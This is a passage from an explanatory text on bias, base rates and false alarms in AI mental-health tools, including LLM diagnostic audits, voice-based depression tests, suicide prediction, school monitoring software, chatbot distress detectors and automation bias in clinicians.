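*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, a 2025 study of emotion software, analysed 2.7 million tweets from the Los Angeles area and scored each one for how strongly it used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. It found that the software predicted more anger (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly less joy (−0.10) in neighbourhoods with more African American residents.

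Those correlations don't prove that the software is wrong, because the residents might have had more to be angry about. To check, the researchers used labels only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect for the tweets that used it most. An outsider may mistake a swear word between friends for hostility, and a model trained on that outsider's labels will learn the same error. In a mental-health tool, the error could appear as a symptom such as irritability or agitation.

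Voice tools may also misread people speaking a second language, who may pause to find words, speak slowly and use a narrower range of pitch. A classifier could count all three towards depression. If a tool flags a Polish nurse in Leeds when she speaks English but not when she speaks Polish on the same afternoon, her mood can't be the reason. The same comparison is a simple test for any tool that claims to work in both languages, but few developers have the data for it, since much of the research still relies on English datasets such as DAIC-WOZ, as *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) points out.

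Idioms of distress can mislead a tool even when its transcription is perfect. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) reports that general-purpose LLMs often fail to interpret the idioms, proverbs and metaphors that Nigerians use to express distress. Literal translation doesn't solve this, because a correct translation may still not sound like a symptom. Training on local examples, as the Nigerian project does, should help if the idiom reliably indicates distress and was missing from the model's training data. The error would then come from a shortage of data rather than from a difference between groups in what the idiom indicates.

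Autistic people often make less eye contact, use fewer facial expressions and speak in a flatter tone than others. These differences are among the diagnostic criteria for autism, but depression software looks for the same signs. A video classifier trained on depressed and healthy adults, none of them autistic, could mistake an autistic adult's still face for evidence of low mood. It could also miss depression in an autistic adult, because depression can't make an already still face much stiller. To test for these errors, researchers would need to study autistic people with and without depression, and confirm the depression with an interview that doesn't rely on facial expression. Comparing an autistic person's recordings with their own earlier ones would probably be more useful than comparing them with other people's.

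### Changing only the patient's identity

An LLM's assessment can also change with details about the patient's identity. Researchers test this by keeping the case the same and changing the name, the pronouns or a phrase such as "a Black woman".

The largest such audit in psychiatry is *Implicit Gender, Racial, and Ethnic Biases in Large Language Models* (Pendse, Jain and colleagues, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*). It tested six LLMs, some general and some medical, on 97 DSM-5 training cases altered to suggest 39 combinations of gender and ethnicity. GPT-4o was the most accurate, so the researchers analysed it in more detail. It named at least one correct diagnosis in 82.8% of cases, but in 70.3% it also added a diagnosis that wasn't in the answer key.

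GPT-4o was more accurate for female patients and less accurate for non-binary ones. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly by race or ethnicity, but it gave two labels, antisocial behaviour and cultural bereavement (grief at losing one's homeland or culture), only to patients of colour. It also used words such as "disruptive" more often for Black men.

The difference in vocabulary is worrying because a clinician who reads "disruptive" may treat the patient accordingly, even if the diagnosis is right. The labels used for only one group are weaker evidence than they seem, because both are rare and a rare label can appear in only one group by chance. If 30 of the 39 identities were people of colour, a label that GPT-4o used five times at random would go only to patients of colour about 27% of the time. The cases also come from American Psychiatric Association teaching material, which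 the models may have encountered in training, and a remembered answer would not change with the patient's name.

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four LLMs on ten psychiatric cases, with the patient's race left out, implied or stated as African American. Diagnoses mostly stayed the same, but treatment recommendations often changed, according to the summary in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025). An audit that checked only the diagnoses would have missed the changes in treatment recommendations.

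A patient's identity probably affects an AI's diagnosis most when the symptoms are unclear. To test this, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases for *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. Half clearly described anorexia nervosa, and half were vague enough to fit other diagnoses, such as depression. A header gave each patient's sex, ethnicity, age, income, English fluency and whether they lived in a city. Ten versions of older LLMs then gave a single diagnosis for each case.

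In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, regardless of the header. In the vague ones, they diagnosed major depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients (the study's term for Latino and Latina). They diagnosed anorexia in 46% of Asian patients and 25% of White patients. Patients with limited English were also slightly more likely to be diagnosed with depression, with odds about 22% higher.

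Some of these results are so extreme that they need checking. None of the ten models' 720 answers about White women with vague symptoms was depression, although one model gave that diagnosis in 62% of the vague cases overall. The rate for White men must therefore have been about 50%. The models diagnosed depression less often in Black men than in White men, so they must have diagnosed it in more than 74% of Black women to reach 62% for all Black patients. Identity alone could explain this only if ten models from five companies all associated depression with Black women and never with White women.

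A simpler explanation is that the vague descriptions weren't the same for every group. The paper quotes phrases such as "seem preoccupied with monitoring intake", but in its printed example the patient "denies preoccupation with food or weight". The study used three writing styles, which could explain this inconsistency. But if one group received more descriptions like the printed example, the models would have been right to diagnose depression more often in that group. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, and they have published all the cases, so other researchers can check this. Until someone does, the sizes of these effects are doubtful.

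### How to tell identity effects from noise

A strict audit has to account for LLMs sometimes giving different answers to the same question. Young and Matthews (2026) measured this variation directly in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They studied pain, which resembles psychiatry in that doctors depend on what patients report and how they behave.

One study gave cases to 17 models in 24 configurations and varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name. It also repeated identical prompts to measure the noise floor, which is how often a model's answer changes when the patient's details stay the same. One small model, Ministral 3, gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of identical prompts. An auditor who changed only the patient's name and saw 35% of this model's ratings change could mistake its ordinary inconsistency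 for bias.

The choice of name can also affect an audit's results. Young and Matthews used two names for each group. Another model, Gemma 3, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men, but nearly all of the gap came from one name, Greg Baker. The other White man, Todd Walsh, got about the same ratings as everyone else. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, Young and Matthews would have reported a racial difference that was probably due to that one name.

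None of the 1,386 comparisons in the main study remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Pain ratings differed by no more than one point out of ten across groups. The opioid results were less precise, and for the six cases the researchers wrote themselves, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Results varied much more between models than between patients.

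These results don't show that LLMs treat psychiatric patients equally. The answers were short and most of the cases were clear, and McCalla and colleagues also found no effect under those conditions. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage in which a patient's race did not harmfully change how urgently LLMs rated them, but a psychiatric history did. Someone like Mrs D may therefore be at more risk from the diagnosis in her record than from her name.

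### Equal accuracy with unequal false alarms

Even a careful audit can miss a problem if it compares only accuracy. Here is an invented tool that tests 100 people from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 20 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Missed | 4 | 16 |
| People without depression | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 16 | 4 |
| Correct answers in total | 80 | 80 |

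The tool is 80% accurate for both groups. But well people in Group A are four times as likely as those in Group B to get a false alarm, and ill people in Group B are four times as likely as those in Group A to be missed. A tool could easily produce this pattern if a sign such as saying "I" were simply more common in Group A.

An obvious response is to require equal sensitivity and equal positive predictive value as well. When depression is more common in one group than in the other, a tool can rarely provide both. Suppose another tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 people:

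| | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 240 | 80 |
| False alarms | 70 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 77% | 47% |

The tool is equally good at recognising illness and health in both groups, but a flag is much more reliable in the group with the higher rate of illness. The other group has fewer ill people to flag correctly and more well people to flag by mistake.

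To give both groups a predictive value of 77%, the developers would have to change the false alarm rate, which is the share of well people whom the tool flags. The rate they need is:

False alarm rate = sensitivity × (people with the illness ÷ people without it) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value

To match the other group on both sensitivity and the share of flagged people who are ill, the tool would need a false-alarm rate in the lower-rate group of 0.8 × (100 ÷ 900) × (0.226 ÷ 0.774), or about 2.6%. It could make only 23 false alarms among the 900 well people, instead of 90, while still finding 80 of the 100 who are ill. Raising the score needed for a flag would reduce false alarms but miss more people with depression, so sensitivity would no longer be equal. Both measures can match only if the tool separates ill people from well people much better in the lower-rate group, and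 a lower rate of illness doesn't make that easier.

Developers have to choose which error to prioritise, and the choice depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a friendly phone call, a missed case is the worse error, so equal sensitivity across groups is the sensible aim. False alarms matter more if a flag could put a diagnosis of schizophrenia in someone's permanent record.

### Whether a tool should use race or sex

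The best argument for using sex or race as an input is that it can make the estimates more accurate. Suppose 10% of the women and 5% of the men who contact a clinic have depression, and the clinic uses the tool from the last example. Of the people it flags, 47% of the women and 30% of the men will have depression. If equal numbers of men and women contact the clinic and the tool ignores sex, it will give everyone it flags a 39% chance of depression, which is too low for the women and too high for the men. Race could help in a different way, because a model given a writer's race could give the word "I" some weight for White users and none for Black users.

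Leaving the demographic field blank doesn't always keep the information out, because a voice usually reveals the speaker's sex, and a name or dialect often suggests ethnicity. Young and Matthews cite a study in which nine LLMs inferred demographic identity from the prose of résumés even after the identifying details were removed.

The main objection is that the base rates may result from misdiagnosis. Figures in *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* show that 36% of Black psychiatric patients in a set of emergency records had a schizophrenia diagnosis, compared with 24% of the others. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the patients, but McCalla and colleagues cite research in which clinicians disproportionately gave African American patients with mood symptoms a schizophrenia-spectrum diagnosis. A model trained on such records with race as an input would be more likely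 to predict schizophrenia for Black patients. Its developers would then test it against diagnoses made in the same way, so the bias would raise its measured accuracy.

Base rates for sex can be uncertain too. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan asked GPT-4o to match descriptions of ADHD symptoms to women, men or an irrelevant option, "basketball". They compared its answers with the proportions in a clinical sample of 2,257 adults with ADHD rather than with an even split. When the prompts used "women" and "men", GPT-4o generally chose women more often than the sample justified. When the prompts used first names, its answers were closer to the sample or to an even split. However, the prompts always listed "women" before "men" but a male name before a female one, so option order could explain some of the difference.

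The clinical sample was also mostly female, while older studies report about two males with ADHD for every female. The same GPT-4o answers could look fair when compared with one of these benchmarks and biased when compared with the other. Counting diagnoses alone can't settle which benchmark is right, because doctors may have overlooked ADHD in girls and women for decades.

Race is also a crude substitute for whatever causes the difference. If Black users avoid writing about depression because of stigma, asking about stigma would identify the people it affects, including White users, and would not mislabel Black users who write openly. A group average can stop people from looking for other causes, as the assault did for Mr E. A clinician who knows that anorexia is more common in girls still has to ask a boy who has lost 15% of his weight whether he is afraid of gaining it back.

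The case for using sex as an input is stronger than the case for using race, because community surveys also find more depression in women, so the difference isn't only a result of who sees a doctor. Some of it may still come from the diagnostic criteria, which give little weight to the irritability, aggression and heavy drinking that depressed men may show instead of sadness. A reasonable rule is to use either characteristic only if it makes the tool more accurate in every group, measured against structured interviews. Developers should still record both for testing, because they can't calculate each group's false alarm rate without them.

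This rule is hard to apply to LLMs. In a simple risk score, developers can see how many points sex adds and remove them. An LLM has no such setting, and its associations with identity can be strong. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), LLMs answered depression and anxiety questionnaires as people with 120 different identities. Those identities accounted for about 70% of the variation in the groups' average scores, compared with 1.5% for the choice of model. A clinic that pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot gives it the patient's name, and usually their sex and ethnicity, without deciding how much each should affect the result.

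## Rare conditions and false alarms

Most of a tool's flags can be wrong even when its sensitivity and specificity look good. In the invented example of two groups with different rates of depression, 77% of the tool's flags were right in one group and 47% in the other. The only difference was the base rate, or how common the condition is among the people tested. Many of the things mental-health tools look for, especially suicide, are far rarer than depression was in either group.

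### Bayes' rule and the Kintsugi voice test

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with a tool's accuracy to give the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The people a mental-health tool flags include those it flags correctly and those who get a false alarm. When a condition is rare, well people so outnumber ill people that even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

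Kintsugi's voice test for depression had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%, according to Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. Suppose a family practice uses it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are depressed, and a mental-health service uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 300 are:

| | 100 of 1,000 depressed | 300 of 1,000 depressed |
|---|---|---|
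| Correctly flagged | 71 | 213 |
| Missed | 29 | 87 |
| False alarms | 234 | 182 |
| All flags | 305 | 395 |
| Share of flags that are right | 23% | 54% |

About three-quarters of the same software's flags are false alarms at the family practice, compared with slightly under half at the mental-health service. The family practice is more typical, since Mazur and colleagues put the rate of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%.

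The same calculation is quicker with odds. The test flags 71% of depressed people and 26% of the others, so it is 2.7 times as likely to flag a depressed person. This number is called the positive likelihood ratio. Before the test, the odds that a patient at the family practice is depressed are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by 2.7, giving 2.7 to 9. The probability of depression therefore rises from 10% to 23%, so a flagged patient is still probably not depressed.

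### How Kintsugi tested it

The study recruited adults in the United States and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, and paid them five dollars. Each person filled in the PHQ-9 and recorded an answer of at least 25 seconds to "How was your day?" on their own phone or computer. The team trained the model on 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and owned part of it.

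Of the 85,530 people who enrolled, only 17% were included in the analysis. Most of the rest failed the eligibility criteria, which excluded incomplete, duplicate and fraudulent surveys, and another 6,574 sent unusable audio. Some of these exclusions were unavoidable in an online study that paid participants. But requiring 25 seconds of speech could also exclude people who are too depressed to say much.

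The reported positive predictive value was 69.3%, three times the figure for the family practice. About 45% of the participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, probably because people with depression are more likely to volunteer for a study about it. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that this high proportion raised the predictive value.

The reference standard was the PHQ-9, so "depressed" in these figures means a score of 10 or more. Some people who score that high don't have major depression. At a practice where 10% of patients have major depression, about 18% of the patients the voice test flags would have it, if the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% for the disorder and the voice test's errors are unrelated to who has it.

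The test also gave no definite answer for 920 of the 4,456 people (about 20%). It returned "Further Evaluation Recommended" when its score fell in a middle band, and the published sensitivity and specificity leave these people out. Their average PHQ-9 score was 9.7, the same as for the whole test group, so depressed and well people were probably set aside at similar rates. At the family practice, that would change the sum as follows:

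| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 186 | 242 |
| Set aside | 21 | 185 | 206 |
| Cleared | 23 | 529 | 552 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The share of correct flags stays at 23%, but the test now finds 56 of the 100 depressed patients instead of 71. If the practice follows up everyone the test flags or sets aside, it has to assess 448 people, almost half its patients, to find 77 with depression.

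Women were overrepresented among the false positives, making up 77.6% of them but 69.4% of the whole test group. Men made up 19.8% of the false positives and 27.9% of the group. The test flagged women more readily whether or not they were depressed. It found 74.0% of depressed women but only 59.3% of depressed men, and its specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men. Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model may have linked a more masculine voice with a lower chance of depression.

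The average PHQ-9 score among the false positives was 6.1, and half scored 7 or more. Scores from 5 to 9 usually indicate mild symptoms, which means many of these people were somewhat unwell. A doctor who called them might find something worth discussing, although a diagnosis of major depression would usually be wrong.

Kintsugi later ran a trial against the SCID. In Kintsugi's slides for the FDA, its founder argued that a test that gave no answer for 35% of patients would still be a large improvement, because fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include any screening for depression. That comparison ignores whether the answers are right. The same slide lists a sensitivity and specificity of 75%. If 10% of the patients tested had depression, 25% of those flagged by such a test would have it.

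Kintsugi announced its closure in February 2026 without FDA clearance, as Hart (2026) reported in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*. Chang put its total spending at $30 million. The consultancy Innolitics, in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), says that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never got to file its De Novo request, the FDA's route for new kinds of device. If so, the FDA never rejected the test, and the closure doesn't show whether it was accurate.

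### Predicting suicide

Suicide is a much harder case. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed people over time, the algorithms had an average sensitivity of 45% and specificity of 95% for suicide. The specificity is far better than Kintsugi's, and the positive likelihood ratio is about 10.

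About 1 person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide in a year. Among a million people, an algorithm with these averages would flag 45 of the 100 who will die and about 50,000 who will not. It would miss the other 55. The next table uses Spittal and colleagues' predictive values for a likelihood ratio of 10:

| Outcome and group | Base rate over a year | Share of flags that are right | False alarms per correct flag |
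|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20 |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 5 |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 66% | 0.5 |

The last row looks usable for predictions over a whole year, but hospital staff mostly need to know about the next few days or weeks, when the base rate is lower. The chance of self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital is 6.5% over a year and 2.1% over four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the algorithms achieved, only 30% of flags would be right over the four weeks.

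Across the real studies that followed people over time, the estimated predictive value for suicide was 6%. The earlier *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* found a value of 2.8% across 36 such studies.

Some papers report that a much higher share of flags are right because of how participants were chosen. In a case-control study, researchers compare people who harmed themselves or died by suicide with people who did not, often in equal numbers, so the base rate in the study is 50% however rare the outcome is elsewhere. In 2018, Simon and colleagues tested a US algorithm that had a sensitivity of 48.1% and a specificity of 95.6% for suicide. Among 3.6 million records of mental-health care, 0.3% of its flags were right. In a study with equal numbers of cases and controls, an algorithm with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in about 92% of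 its flags.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves and offer them all aftercare. However, they judged only 3 of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

### What REACH VET's evaluations found

REACH VET, the Veterans Affairs (VA) list of patients at highest predicted risk, is the main test of what such predictions achieve in practice. Clinicians reassess the care of each veteran on the list, contact the veteran, and may write a safety plan, which sets out what to do and whom to call in a crisis.

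McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) evaluated the programme in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. Of 30,288 veterans listed between March 2017 and June 2018, 84 died by suicide within six months, a rate of 0.28%, or about 1 in 360. The rate in the next tier down was 0.16%.

Calling the other 359 false alarms would be misleading, because REACH VET predicts that someone's risk is high, and most people at high risk survive. Some may also have survived because a clinician called, and every death the programme prevents makes its predictions look less accurate. So the predictive value alone can't show whether the programme works.

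The evaluation therefore compared outcomes for listed veterans with those for earlier veterans whom the algorithm would have listed. Measuring only the listed veterans, before and after they joined, would have been misleading because people tend to reach the top tier at their worst and many improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues found the earlier group by applying the algorithm to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme began. They compared how much each group changed, then subtracted the difference between the same two periods for veterans just below the cut-off.

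By this measure, listed veterans completed 0.31 more outpatient appointments each over six months and had fewer psychiatric admissions. Those without a recent safety plan were about 8 percentage points more likely to get one. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 5 percentage points more than expected, although the fall was only 2 points before the researchers adjusted for age and sex. That is a large change for a simple adjustment, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

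The evaluation found no difference in deaths. Its estimate for suicide is compatible with anything from 6 fewer to 19 more deaths per 10,000 listed veterans. McCarthy and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 430,598 observations to detect a 10% reduction, but had about 146,000. A later analysis, which McCarthy cites in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, again found no effect on deaths.

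One argument for keeping REACH VET is that other screening misses many patients who die by suicide. The VA also asks patients directly about thoughts of death or self-harm, using the ninth question of the PHQ-9, but 72% of suicides were among patients whose answer did not count as a positive screen. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in *Veteran Suicide* (2022) that REACH VET identified veterans whom other screening had not flagged.

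### Software that scans pupils' messages

REACH VET works with the records of people already in care, whereas monitoring software in US schools scans what ordinary pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence or other dangers. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies selling such monitoring. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, six said their staff reviewed the flags, and twelve monitored pupils around the clock.

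Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates, so the best figures come from school districts. In Lawrence, Kansas, software called Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 about homework. The Associated Press obtained the data through a public records request (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). A student told Lurye that the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

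Officials judged that about a third of the alerts deserved attention. That is far higher than the share of correct alerts any suicide algorithm would produce in the general population, but whether an alert deserves attention is a much looser test than whether a pupil will attempt suicide or has a disorder. The alerts also covered things other than mental health, such as suspected nudity in a photography class's work. The software's sensitivity is unknown because nobody knows how many pupils in distress it missed.

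*Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that AI monitoring flagged nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, in a year, about 10% of the district. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. Pupils there may be in more distress than others, or they may write more stories with violent scenes. The principal called in one pupil after she wrote such a story.

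School officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. They may be right, but their results haven't been compared with those of similar schools that don't use it. A companion story to the Vancouver investigation, *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, reports that no independent research shows the monitoring makes pupils safer.

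### Chatbot makers' distress detectors

Chatbot companies monitor far more people, and the conversations they look for are rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is roughly 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million or so weekly users its 2025 figures imply. OpenAI accepts that a detector has to "tolerate some false positives" to find a useful share of these conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

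OpenAI has not published its detector's sensitivity and specificity, but figures for a different detector give an idea of the scale. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter for text conversations with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8% for suicide risk. In its test set, 87.5% of the flags were correct. The published error counts imply that about one in seven test conversations involved suicide, roughly 90 times OpenAI's rate.

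In a million users at OpenAI's rate, the same filter would do this:

| | Signs of suicidal planning | No such signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,450 | 21,967 | 23,417 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 976,533 | 976,583 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 6% of the flags would be correct, with 15 false alarms for each correct one. For half of them to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.85%. This estimate is rough because the filter classifies conversations while OpenAI counts people. If someone has 20 conversations a week, the filter can make a mistake in each one. OpenAI's 0.15% also comes from its own detection methods, and if they wrongly flagged only 1 user in 1,000, false alarms could make up most of that figure.

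OpenAI also uses detection to alert people outside the conversation. Parents could already get a notification if a linked teenager's account showed signs of acute distress, and in May 2026 the company began offering similar alerts for adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. If the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send a short message without details of the chat. OpenAI admits that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

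Human review works as a second test. If reviewers dismissed 90% of the false alarms in the table and kept 90% of the correct flags, about 37% of the notifications would be correct. But a detector like this one, covering 800 million users, would send reviewers about 19 million cases a week. A small team can keep up only if few people enrol or if the software flags only the most obvious cases, which means missing more people.

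Missed cases are even harder to count than false alarms. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. When reviewers find no failures in a sample of n, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence, or 0.5% for a sample of 600. A rate of 0.5% would still mean 100 missed cases in 20,000 conversations. It is also more than three times the share of ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning, so on a general chatbot, a detector could miss every one of those users and reviewers could still find no failures in a sample of 600.

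### When false alarms are acceptable

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that a tool's low predictive value may not matter if a high-risk result does no harm and the follow-up has other benefits. They also object to sorting people into "high risk" and "low risk", and would rather give the clinician a probability, as heart-disease calculators do. Fazel helped develop OxSATS, a suicide-risk calculator.

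The argument can be written as a simple rule. Following up a flag is worthwhile on average if:

Benefit of a correct flag ÷ harm of a false alarm > number of false alarms per correct flag

The voice test at the family practice gives 3.3 false alarms per correct flag, the chatbot filter gives 15, and predicting suicide in the general population gives about 1,000. Whether a tool is worth using also depends on how much harm each false alarm does, including the cost of the follow-up, so a tool with 1,000 false alarms per correct flag can be worth using when one with 3.3 is not.

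The argument is strongest when a flag leads only to a phone call. If a nurse spends 15 minutes on each of the voice test's 305 flags, the calls take 76 hours, or just over an hour for each depressed patient found. Patients who get an unnecessary call lose a few minutes, and those with mild symptoms may be glad of it. A school counsellor in Vancouver similarly defended false alarms because they let her meet pupils she didn't know.

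Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite a US model by Ross and colleagues in which a phone call and a safety plan would be cost-effective for primary care patients if at least 0.07% of flags correctly predicted a suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs much more, was 0.2%. In the general population, 0.1% of the algorithms' flags are correct, so the call and safety plan would be cost-effective but the therapy would not. But this calculation depends on how many suicides the calls prevent, and the REACH VET evaluations, the closest real test, have not shown that the calls prevent any.

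Calls also take up limited staff time, which the rule can fail to account for. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that nearly 190 alerts, many outside school hours, overwhelmed staff in the first few weeks after Lawrence introduced Gaggle, and that the superintendent blamed insufficient training. Staff who receive mostly false alarms may also start to ignore them. The practice could instead ask all 1,000 patients to fill in the PHQ-9, which takes a few minutes and is the standard the voice test tries to match. The voice test is most useful for patients who would never fill in the form.

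A false alarm that brings in the police can do serious harm. In Tennessee in 2023, a 13-year-old girl joked about killing Mexicans after friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. Gaggle flagged the joke. According to her mother and the family's lawsuit, the police arrested, interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. The alert was about violence, but the same software also scans for signs of mental illness. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, about one for every seven alerts. Lurye's report doesn't include the number of those children who were in danger. A lawyer quoted in it says that many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

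A correct flag can save a child's life, since the police may be the only people who can reach the child during a suicide attempt. That justifies sending officers when someone has read the messages and believes an attempt is under way, but not after every flag when two in three are false, let alone 15 in 16. Even a correct flag can do harm if armed officers frighten a suicidal teenager, and pupils who have seen this happen may stop writing about their feelings where the software can detect them.

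The Tennessee case also shows that a developer can't promise that the follow-up to an alert will be harmless. The same alert can lead to a chat with a counsellor in one district and a night in jail in another. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school had not used the software as intended and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment", but a state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. O'Daffer and Bloss also found two companies whose own staff respond to crises and may contact the police at their discretion.

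A wrong psychiatric label can harm a patient, even though adding "depression" to a record takes a second and doesn't send anyone to their home. If the family practice recorded every flag from the voice test as a diagnosis, 234 patients would have a wrong one. Some might take an antidepressant they don't need. Others might later see a doctor who blames their tiredness on depression and doesn't test their thyroid. The rule is hard to apply because these harms occur years afterwards in other clinics, where nobody would trace them to a voice test.

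A call that finds nothing wrong can correct the flag within minutes, but a wrong diagnosis stays in the record until someone questions it. The practice could avoid most of this harm by recording the result as a positive screen that is right about a quarter of the time among its patients, and entering a diagnosis only after a clinician has interviewed the patient.

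## How a wrong output becomes a clinical decision

A wrong output harms a patient only when somebody acts on it. In a clinic, several people may read the output before that happens, and each could correct it or make it look more certain than it is.

### From intake report to prescription

Take the version of Ms C who has bipolar I disorder. She is six weeks into a depression, and years ago she spent ten days hardly sleeping and emptied her savings account. She refers herself to a clinic through an intake chatbot, and the error reaches her prescription in four steps:

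1. The chatbot asks about the past two weeks, then sends the clinic a PHQ-9 score of 19 and a suggestion of major depression. Every symptom in the report is real.
2. Her doctor reads the report before the appointment. It already explains why she can't sleep or work, so he spends the half hour on her sleep, her job and her safety, and doesn't ask about mania.
3. He enters "major depressive disorder" in her record. Later clinicians will take this for his own finding, although he mostly confirmed the chatbot's.
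4. He prescribes an antidepressant without a mood-stabilising drug.

The most serious danger is that the antidepressant will trigger mania. Guidelines generally advise against prescribing an antidepressant alone for bipolar I disorder. For Ms C, another manic episode could lead to new debts, a lost job or a hospital admission.

Even if Ms C doesn't become manic, she could lose months to the wrong treatment. An antidepressant can take 4 to 12 weeks to show whether it works, according to *AI-assisted prediction of differential response to antidepressant classes using electronic health records*, and each failed attempt prolongs the illness and exposes the patient to side effects. Two failed attempts could take 24 weeks. They might not make her doctor doubt the diagnosis, because antidepressants often fail in people who do have major depression, so the doctor could reasonably try a third drug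 for an illness she doesn't have. About a third of patients are not in remission after as many as four antidepressants, as Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) note in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*.

Nobody knows how often AI tools cause this kind of harm. Most experiments on AI advice measure only a clinician's decision about a written case, so they show whether wrong advice changes the decision but not what happens to a patient afterwards.

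### Automation bias and justified trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to do something because the software didn't prompt them to. Ms C's doctor made an omission error when he didn't ask about mania.

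A doctor can agree with a tool without showing automation bias. Suppose that, of every 100 people who come to the clinic with Ms C's current symptoms, 90 have major depression and 10 have bipolar disorder. A doctor who knows nothing else should think a report of "major depression" is probably right. If Ms C's sister then describes the ten days without sleep, the 90% figure no longer applies, and keeping to the report would be a commission error.

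The doctor's trust is justified if he bases it on how often the tool is right in such cases and on what else he knows. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* calls this trust calibration, meaning that clinicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. The burden of checking matters too, as it did with Mrs D's infection, and asking about past mania takes only a minute or two.

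To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, first recorded their independent judgements, then counted the correct ones that wrong AI advice overturned. The rate was 7%, although the AI improved performance overall. Many trials compare only average scores, which can't show whether a particular clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one.

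### Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

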